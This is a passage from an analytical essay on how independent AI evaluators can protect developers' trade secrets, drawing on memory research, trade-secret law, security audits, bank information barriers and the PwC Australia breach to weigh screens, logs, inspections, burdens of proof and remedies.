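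Telling people to ignore something helps a little. Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies of inadmissible evidence in 2006. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes their finding that the effect on verdicts after a judge's warning was small but robust. Warnings worked less well against evidence that favoured the prosecution when the judge gave no reason, or said only that it was obtained illegally. An evaluator should therefore explain to its staff why A's method is sensitive, although other studies disagree about whether reasons help.

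None of this shows that a researcher would reveal A's secret to B. The experiments measured whether knowledge affects people's decisions, but a leak requires B to learn something from the decisions she makes. She might check B's training data more carefully because of what she saw at A. That could improve the evaluation, and B might never work out why she did it.

The more useful lesson for a screen is that the person who has seen the secret shouldn't be the one to judge the risk. Some judges said they would withdraw from the case involving the admission to a lawyer. But Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges can tell which information they are able to ignore, and suggest that judges should sometimes withdraw even when they feel no influence. An evaluator shouldn't clear a researcher to work on B just because she sincerely says she can ignore A's method.

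### Ideas that people mistake for their own

Psychologists call unconscious plagiarism cryptomnesia. In the standard experiment, which Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published in 1989, people take turns suggesting solutions to a problem, and later try to recall their own and then think of new ones. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3 to 9 per cent of cases. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) found substantially more plagiarism when people searched for words in puzzles alongside a computer partner.

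Even if only 3 per cent of a researcher's suggestions came from someone else, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one of 20 suggestions she made to B was borrowed. At 9 per cent, the chance would be 85 per cent. The real rate could be far lower for a professional who knows that A's ideas are secret, and a borrowed idea might not have come from A.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested what happens when people work on someone else's idea. Students in groups of four suggested unusual uses for things like bricks and paper clips. They then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, imagined others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to list their own original ideas. In the first experiment, each student wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 ideas that had been left alone and about 1.4 that the student had improved. In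 a second experiment, about improving student life, the averages were 0.62 and about 1.6.

Earlier experiments by the same group found that improving an idea twice could produce up to 13 times as many plagiarised ideas, and that paying people to avoid the mistake did not remove the effect. This is a problem for evaluators, whose job involves improving developers' ideas. A researcher who spends three weeks finding holes in A's monitoring and proposing repairs may later remember the repaired design as entirely hers, a mistake she would be less likely to make about a document she had only read.

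The students also had to produce 16 new ideas, but in the first experiment nearly three of these, on average, were old ones from the week before. Improving ideas did not make this error more common. But Perfect and Stark describe earlier studies in which people made it more often if they thought judges had rated an idea highly or an expert had come up with it. A method that worked at a leading developer meets both conditions.

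In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016), people worked in pairs and later recalled either their own ideas or their partner's. After a delay, they made more mistakes about whose idea was whose, because they became worse at checking where a remembered idea had come from. A waiting period before the researcher works on B therefore gives A's method time to lose value, but it also makes her less likely to remember that the method was A's.

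People in these experiments credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas as their own. A researcher could likewise withhold a good idea of her own because she wrongly believes it came from A. B would then lose useful advice without any benefit to A.

These participants were mostly students with little at stake, and nobody had told them that the ideas were trade secrets. A professional researcher might remember more reliably which ideas came from A. She could normally check her notes, but a return-or-destroy undertaking requires her to return or delete them. A could keep a short list of the most sensitive items and let the evaluator consult it before the researcher advises any competitor. Sending A the advice to check would reveal B's business, so someone from the evaluator would have to read the list at A's office. An AI auditor whose operators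 can erase its memory would avoid the problem.

### Clauses about memory

Someone who misuses confidential information by honest mistake can still be liable. In the English case *Seager v. Copydex* (1967), an inventor described a carpet grip to a company during negotiations that failed. The company later developed a similar grip, sincerely believing that the idea was its own, but the Court of Appeal still held it liable for using his confidential information. An evaluator that passed A's method to B by mistake could face a similar claim.

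Some technology companies avoid such disputes with a residuals clause, which lets the recipient's staff use anything they retain in unaided memory, provided they did not memorise it on purpose. The clause usually excludes patents and copyrights. It suits two companies that meet often and don't want to sue each other over every similar product. It would protect an evaluator's staff who cannot help remembering what they have read.

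A residuals clause would also permit much of what A fears, because people remember a one-sentence training method without trying. A developer that signed a broad residuals clause would find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable measures to protect the method.

A narrower clause could let a researcher reuse general skills, such as how to design a test or what kinds of failure to look for, but not training methods, data mixtures or the results of failed experiments. Some cases would still be disputed, such as whether she could ask B about the kind of monitoring gap she had found at A, but she would at least know which information she had to protect.

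### Is a screen enough?

People who think screens are enough can point out that many secrets expire quickly. Even a training method loses value as other companies discover it or A publishes it. A also accepts that its own engineers may leave for B, so a screened evaluator adds little risk.

One proven leak could also end a researcher's career and her employer's access to developers. Most of what evaluators learn would not help a rival anyway. Knowing that A's model deceives users in 2 per cent of tests wouldn't help B build a better one. Even with a description of A's training method, B would still have to find the right data and settings.

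The case against screens rests on the exceptions. One sentence about a failed approach could save months of work at B, even without any data or settings. The secret is most valuable in the first few months, when the evaluator is most likely to want to assign its newly experienced researcher to B. Fear for her reputation deters her only if she thinks someone could trace the leak, which Lord Hope thought could be very difficult. It does not stop her from sharing ideas she believes are her own.

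I would give most weight to the point about expiry, because it tells an evaluator how long a screen needs to last.

The argument from reputation applies only to deliberate leaks. It is true that most findings are not recipes, but that supports putting a screen around the few that are, and A can identify those before the researcher arrives.

Suppose an evaluator's employee reads about developer A's method in January, while embedded there, and the evaluator wants to send her to developer B in April. The ban on working inside two developers at the same time, which Reuters reported in October, would not help, because she would have left A but would still remember the method. The evaluator should send someone else to read B's training records and advise B on training. She could still run tests that her colleagues wrote before she went to A. The screen should end when A publishes the method or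 on a date fixed in the contract, whichever comes first.

If she is the evaluator's only specialist in model internals, that screen could leave B's model without its most demanding test. Protecting A's secret would then leave B and the public worse off. The balancing test from the patent cases is useful here. A could agree in advance that a sole specialist may examine a competitor's model, as long as she works from its weights and activations and stays away from its training staff. She would also have to give her findings to a colleague who has never seen A's material, and the colleague would present them to B and answer its questions. A hint could still get through in the findings, but B would have much less chance to draw one out of her in conversation.

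The screen lasts only as long as the employee who saw developer A's method works for the evaluator. If she resigns in May to train models for developer B in San Francisco, A can remind her of her duty of secrecy and warn B not to ask about the method. If B's next model then shows a similar improvement, A will have to prove that B got the method from her, when B's engineers could have found it in a published paper or worked it out themselves.

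## Checking that the arrangements were kept

If developer A suspects that an evaluator's employee took its training method to developer B, an investigation might establish that nobody copied the file describing the method, but probably not whether the employee told someone about it over dinner. A clean result should therefore reassure A only about the kinds of leak the checks could have found.

### What each check can find

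| Check | Who usually performs it | What it can find | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access logs and reviews | The evaluator's security staff | Odd downloads, hijacked accounts, people who left a project but can still open its files | Conversations, photographs of a screen, machines that send no logs |
| Outside security audit | A firm that the evaluator hires | Rules that nobody follows, badly protected systems | Misuse by people with permission, anything outside the audit's scope |
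| Planted markers | The developer | Which copy of a document leaked | Paraphrases, and copies that the developer never sees |
| Interviews and signed declarations | The evaluator or its lawyers | Honest mistakes | Lies, and slips that nobody noticed |
| Inspection by the developer | The developer's staff or lawyers | Missing controls, its own files in the wrong place | What happened on a rival's project, unless it sees the rival's secrets too |
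| Oversight by a public body | A regulator's inspectors | Careless habits, audits that were too lenient | Most single leaks, because inspectors visit rarely |

METR's central log system monitors for events such as unauthorised access to data, and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. METR also periodically reviews access permissions to find any that it should have removed.

Logs are weakest against people who are allowed to see the material. If a researcher opens A's training records 40 times, she may be stealing them or just doing her job. Alerts also lose value when most are false, because staff stop taking them seriously. METR added new alerts and worked to reduce this "noise" after a thief used one of its keys unnoticed for three weeks.

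### What a security audit covers

Evaluators often cite SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant examines how an organisation protects data. In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to 12 months.

Suppose an evaluator has a rule that anyone leaving a project loses access to its files within a day. For a Type I report, the accountant would read the rule and check that the evaluator had a process in place for applying it on a given date, such as 1 March. For a Type II report covering March to August, the accountant would pick some of the people who left projects in those months and compare the dates they left with the dates their access ended. If one of them kept access for three weeks, the report would list that as an exception.

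METR had a Type I report by February 2026. Apollo Research wrote in November 2025 that it was working towards a Type II report and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A developer should give Type II much more weight, because a Type I report covers the rules on a single day, which is little evidence of how they work months later.

Even a Type II audit normally relies on samples. If an evaluator mishandled 2 per cent of its access changes and the accountant examined 25 of the changes, there would be a 60 per cent chance that the sample included none of the mishandled ones. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the evaluator chooses whether it also covers confidentiality. A developer should therefore read the full report, including its exceptions and exclusions, instead of accepting a badge on a website.

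An accountant can confirm that B's team had no permission to open A's folder, which is useful, but cannot test whether two researchers discussed A's model in a corridor.

### Markers and decoys

A developer can make leaks traceable by giving each reader a slightly different version of a document. If the text has ten places where either of two phrases would do, there are 1,024 possible versions. If a passage later appears in the press, the developer can use its wording to identify whose copy it came from. However, two readers who compare their copies can find the differences and remove them.

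Markers in the wording don't survive a paraphrase. If A instead plants a false fact, such as a wrong figure for the amount of data it used, and watches for anyone repeating it, the evaluator will be judging A's model on false evidence and could reasonably refuse to publish anything based on A's documents again. If A wants a marker in the content, it should pick something with no bearing on the findings, such as an invented project name.

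The bigger weakness of markers is that A has to see the leaked copy to trace it. Journalists publish what they receive, but a rival would keep the document on its own computers. Markers are therefore much better at tracing public leaks than leaks to B, which A probably fears more.

The evaluator could put a decoy in A's folder, a tempting file that nobody needs for the evaluation, and have its system send an alert as soon as anyone opens it. This would catch a curious colleague from B's team who had found a way in, or a thief using a stolen account. It wouldn't catch a member of A's team who read only what she was supposed to read and then talked about it.

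### Interviews and declarations

Evaluators can ask staff to confirm in writing, every few months and when they leave, that they have kept A's secrets. But a liar or someone who has forgotten a slip will also sign. KPMG's solicitors collected such assurances in Prince Jefri's case, and the judges still found a real risk of disclosure.

Asking researchers what they did works better than asking whether they broke the rules. It is easy to answer "Have you disclosed confidential information?" with a quick no. "Which AI tools did you use on the transcripts, and who else was in the room when you discussed them?" may lead a researcher to realise that she made a mistake. METR gives staff a dedicated Slack channel for flagging possible lapses, which makes honest answers more likely. If an evaluator dismissed people for every slip, staff would soon stop reporting them.

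Declarations have some value against liars too, because a researcher who signs one can't claim she didn't know the rule, and a false declaration is itself evidence against her.

### How much a clean result is worth

The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often evaluators leak or how many leaks the checks catch.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 evaluations lead to a leak. If the checks catch 30 per cent of leaks and raise no false alarms, they find 30 and miss 70. The 900 evaluations without a leak also pass, so 70 of the 970 that pass had a leak. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a leak only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

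If 100 of 1,000 evaluations had a leak, and the checks catch 90 per cent of leaks with no false alarms, 910 evaluations pass and 10 of those had a leak, which is about 1 per cent. In general, if *p* is the chance of a leak before the checks and *d* is the share of leaks that the checks detect, the chance after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Adding checks helps only if they catch different leaks. Three independent checks that each catch 30 per cent of leaks would together catch about 66 per cent, and a clean result from all three would lower the chance that a leak occurred to under 4 per cent. But if all three look for copied files, they will all miss leaks through conversation, and the chance will stay close to 7 per cent.

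False alarms matter when someone has to decide how to respond to a positive result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 evaluations involve a leak, and the checks catch 30 per cent of the leaks but wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other evaluations. They would flag 30 real leaks and 45 innocent evaluations, so 60 per cent of accusations based on a flag alone would be wrong.

### What banks' trading records show

Banks are the best precedent for measuring whether barriers work. A bank's lenders and advisers can learn that a client is about to announce a takeover or a bad quarter, and its traders could profit from knowing. Banks put barriers between the two groups, and EU law lets a bank continue trading a client's shares if the barrier keeps the information from the traders. Because every trade leaves a record, researchers can look for leaks in the trading results without relying on the bank's description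 of its rules.

Nejat Seyhun, a finance professor, concluded in a 2008 study that the barriers in securities firms were "porous and ineffective". A bank that advises a company can legally count as an insider there, and must then report its trades in the company's shares to the US securities regulator. *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* (2018), a larger study by Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, found 1,570 such trades between 1975 and 2016 and compared each share's later performance with the market's. The banks beat the market by about 6 per cent within 20 trading days. The gain rose to about 11 per cent over longer periods, but with so few trades that could have been chance.

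The study's headline return of more than 25 per cent above the market appears to rest on trades that the researchers selected for having gained more than 5 per cent, so it is a poor guide to a typical trade. The 6 per cent result is more useful. It shows that banks with access to secrets traded well, but not whether the secrets crossed a barrier or the traders were good at their jobs.

Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber did much more to separate the two explanations in *Know Your Customer* (2023, updated July 2026). They combined Germany's register of bank loans with supervisors' records of every trade by banks with a German licence. The data covered about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, and they examined how each bank traded with its own money.

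A bank trades in the right direction if, for example, it buys before good news and sells afterwards. Coin flips would achieve this 25 per cent of the time, and the banks did so 25.7 per cent of the time across all events. When a bank was a major lender to the company, its chance of doing so rose by 6.2 percentage points around unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2 per cent, which should have been the hardest news to predict.

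Haselmann and colleagues then tested whether lenders traded better because they understood their borrowers' businesses better. If so, their advantage should also have appeared before the loan began and after it ended, but it appeared only while the loan was active. The researchers also looked at events, such as joint ventures, that involved both a borrower and a company the bank had not lent to. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the second company's shares in the right direction around these events, but had no such advantage around that company's other news, a pattern that expertise explains poorly.

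Haselmann and colleagues could not observe anyone passing on a secret, but they found evidence consistent with information passing through risk managers, who sit above the barrier because banking rules require someone to see all of a bank's exposures. A risk manager who knows about a borrower's troubles may change the traders' limits, and the change is a hint. At an evaluator, a senior reviewer who reads every team's drafts could give a similar hint by asking B's team an unusually pointed question.

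By contrast, *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) found little sign in records from individual brokers that investment banks' clients traded on the banks' secrets about takeovers, share issues and loans. The paper suggests that institutions avoid using inside information in ways that someone could trace. Both this study and the German one could be right, since this one concerns information leaving the bank for its clients, while the German study concerns information moving inside the bank. Together they suggest that people are less likely to misuse information when someone could trace it.

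Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, explains why ineffective barriers last. Regulators mostly inspected banks' policies and procedures, and seldom compared them with the trading records. When journalists asked about a suspicious trade, the bank cited its barrier. In 2007, for instance, JP Morgan's traders began buying shares in Rural Cellular while its bankers were advising Verizon on a secret plan to buy the company. Rural Cellular's share price jumped 34 per cent when Verizon announced the deal. The traders may just have been lucky, and nobody could disprove JP Morgan's statement that its barriers had held.

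A non-profit evaluator probably leaks less often than a bank, because a trading desk makes money from a secret within weeks and the evaluator has no comparable way to profit. But its leaks would also be much harder to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise in a rate from 25 to 31 per cent, a researcher needs roughly 800 events in each of the two groups being compared. An evaluator might test a dozen unreleased models a year, and the only visible result of a leak would be a better next model from a rival, which usually happens without a leak.

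### PwC Australia

The accounting firm PwC Australia is the clearest recent case of a firm breaking promises of secrecy. From 2013 to 2016 Peter Collins, a partner there, took part in confidential government consultations about new laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He had signed multiple confidentiality agreements, according to Parliament of Australia's *PwC*. He shared what he learned with colleagues in Australia and abroad to help clients get around the laws. The Canberra Times reported that emails showed 63 people had received the information.

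Parliament of Australia's *The PwC breach of confidentiality obligations* records that the tax office learned in April 2016, three months after the main law took effect, that companies were working to avoid it. Finding the cause took far longer. PwC made thousands of claims that its internal documents were legally privileged, and the tax office identified a possible breach of confidentiality only in late 2017. In 2018 the police said they had too little information to assess the matter, and in July 2020 the tax office referred it to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax advisers. The public learned about it in January 2023, about five years after the tax office first suspected a breach and at least nine years after Collins first received the secrets.

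PwC's own checks also missed the breach. Luke Sayers, who ran the firm until 2020, told a Senate committee that he learned of it only in 2023. He cited PwC's report, according to which a flawed internal investigation had left the firm believing until 2021 that nobody had broken the agreements.

Secrecy rules also slowed the discovery by limiting what the tax office could tell the Treasury, whose secrets had leaked. An AI evaluator could be in the same position if it found that a researcher had told B about A's method, because its contract with B might forbid it to discuss B's project with anyone. Each contract should let the evaluator tell a secret's owner about a leak, even when the explanation involves another client.

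PwC's international network hired the law firm Linklaters to investigate what information had reached other countries, then published a statement of about one page. It said that most of the recipients had not known the information was confidential, and that six people should have asked whether it was. The network refused to show the report to the Senate committee, even in confidence, and turned down Britain's accounting regulator, which had no power to demand it. A developer that wants to see the results of an investigation into a leak should put that right in the contract, since the evaluator will otherwise own the report.

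If an evaluator deletes its access logs after a year, most of the useful ones will be gone by the time a suspicion like the tax office's arises. Evaluators should keep logs for at least as long as the secret is likely to be valuable. The logs usually don't need to contain any of the secret itself.

### Who inspects the evaluator

Developers could ask for the right to inspect an evaluator's systems, which commercial contracts often include. A would want to confirm that only the approved people had opened its files. But an unrestricted inspection would cause three problems.

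A's inspectors might see the evaluator's private test questions, and A could then train its next model to pass them. They might also see which of A's employees had talked to the evaluator. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, staff at any developer would have reason to fear that. The inspectors might see B's secrets too. If the evaluator keeps all its logs in one system, showing them to A would reveal that it has another project, with its own codename, staff and busy weeks.

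The evaluator can reduce the risk by keeping separate logs for each project and letting A see only its own. Interview notes and unreleased tests should be excluded from inspection. An accountant or security firm that both sides trust could inspect everything else. A would send a question, such as whether anyone outside the approved list had opened its folder since March, and the inspector would answer yes or no and describe any exception. A Type II report covers some of these checks for all clients at once, which is cheaper than letting five developers each send a team.

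An inspector who can see only A's project will miss the leak that A fears most, because the evidence would lie partly in A's files and partly in what the evaluator's staff said or did at B. An inspector with access to both projects would have a much better chance of connecting the evidence, but no developer would give that access to an inspector chosen by a rival. This is the strongest argument for an auditor of auditors.

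The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect firms that audit listed companies. The board can read the firms' files on individual clients. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

That precedent also shows that an overseer can leak confidential information. In 2015, an inspector left the board to join KPMG and took information about which KPMG audits the board planned to examine. KPMG staff used such information to prepare for the inspections. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and staff cheating on training exams. A regulator for AI evaluators would hold information about several rival developers at once, so it would need its own barriers, waiting periods and logs.

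No public body yet checks whether AI evaluators keep secrets properly. California's legislature advanced SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, in 2026, according to *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If a state decides which organisations may verify AI systems, it could also require them to protect secrets and inspect whether they do. Until a public body has that power, evaluators could jointly hire one firm to inspect them all against the same rules, though they would be paying their own inspector.

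### Records that protect the innocent

Most checks are designed to find breaches, but an evaluator also needs a way to prove that it kept to the arrangements. Suppose it writes a new test for hidden goals in March, reads developer A's internal research in April and uses the test at developer B in June. If A recognises its own idea in the test and complains, the evaluator needs to show that it wrote the test before it read the research.

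If the evaluator has notes from March describing the test, the complaint fails. A must be able to trust the date of the notes, since anyone can change the date on a computer file. Before the visit, the evaluator can add a long random number to its notes, hash them and send the hash to A or to a timestamping service. In a dispute, A can check the notes against that hash.

This proves that the idea existed before the visit, but it doesn't help with ideas the evaluator had afterwards. For those, the best evidence is a record of who worked on the idea and what they had seen. If three people who never had access to A's files developed the test, and their drafts show each step from a published paper to the final version, A will struggle to argue that the test came from its files.

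Software companies have long worked this way when imitating a competitor's product. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted a substitute for the basic software in IBM's personal computers. One group studied IBM's software and described what it did, and programmers who had never seen IBM's code wrote a new version from the description. An evaluator could likewise ask a researcher who knows A's secrets to stay out of a project, and keep a record that she did. B's engineers should also keep dated notes, since they may have to show that a better training method was their own work.

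Logs can clear a researcher as well as incriminate her. If A's method reaches B and the logs show that she never opened the file describing it, investigators can turn to the people who did. That is a good reason for staff to accept monitoring, as long as they can see their own records if they are accused.

### Who has to prove what

In US trade-secret cases, the owner normally has to prove that someone misused the secret. This favours whoever leaked it, because other people hold most of the evidence. The English judges in Prince Jefri's case put the burden of proof on KPMG, but they were deciding whether it could continue a job, not whether it owed damages for a leak.

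Tuch proposes that banks publish their returns on shares about which they held clients' secrets, next to several comparison figures. If a bank did unusually well only when it held secrets, regulators could infer that its barrier had failed and fine it unless it offered a convincing explanation. He accepts that this would not show whether information about a particular deal had leaked. The method also needs many trades, so it won't work for AI evaluators.

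Placing the whole burden of proof on the evaluator would be unfair, since no one can prove that a conversation never took place. It would also let a developer that disliked a report allege a leak and end the evaluator's access when the evaluator could not disprove it.

A better contract would split the burden. A would first have to show that its secret was in the material the evaluator received, and that something specific, such as an unusual detail in B's published method, suggests a leak. A general improvement in B's model would not be enough. The evaluator would then have to produce its logs, staffing records and any dated notes. If it had kept them as agreed, A would still have to prove the leak. If it had deleted them early or never kept them, an arbitrator could assume they would have supported A. The evaluator would be responsible for keeping records, which it can control, but would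 not have to prove that nothing leaked.

### Remedies after a breach

The first remedy is to act quickly. When A learns of a leak, it can cancel keys, bring forward an announcement or apply for a patent on the method before someone else publishes it. It can also write to B, which gives B's lawyers a reason to keep the method out of B's next model. Under US law, a company that unknowingly receives a stolen secret is in a much weaker position if it keeps using the secret after learning that it was stolen.

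Courts can order people to stop using a secret and award damages for the owner's loss or the other side's gain. For wilful and malicious theft, the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows additional damages of up to twice that amount. The owner has three years to sue from the date it discovered the misuse, or should have discovered it with reasonable care, so a developer that ignores warning signs can lose its claim. A court order can't undo what B's engineers have learned about the method. The contract should also require a small evaluator to carry insurance, so that it can pay any damages.

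The PwC case suggests that remedies can be very uneven. According to the Parliament of Australia, up to A$180 million in tax a year was at risk. The accountants' professional body fined PwC A$50,000, the most it could impose at the time. Collins lost his registration as a tax agent for two years, and the financial regulator barred him from financial services for eight. PwC stood down nine partners, and an investment firm agreed to take over the part of its business that advised governments. The commercial loss was probably a much stronger warning to other firms than the fine. The Tax Practitioners Board closed its last cases in October 2025, according to Ravlic (2025). It had ordered PwC to report every six months on how it was improving its handling of confidentiality agreements and conflicts of interest.

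Regular reports of that kind would be a better response to a careless leak than a ban. The evaluator could remove the people responsible from the project, pay for an outside investigation, tell its other clients and accept inspections every six months for two years. A ban makes sense for deliberate theft or a cover-up. If every slip led to a ban, staff would stop reporting slips, and the public could lose one of very few qualified evaluators.

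Developers also have a reason to exaggerate breaches by evaluators that criticise them, so the contract should require an arbitrator, or someone else neither side controls, to confirm a serious breach before the developer can end access because of it. The developer could still cut off a compromised account immediately. The evaluator should keep its right to publish findings it has already made, subject to the usual redactions, because a leaked training method doesn't make findings about the model's behaviour less accurate.
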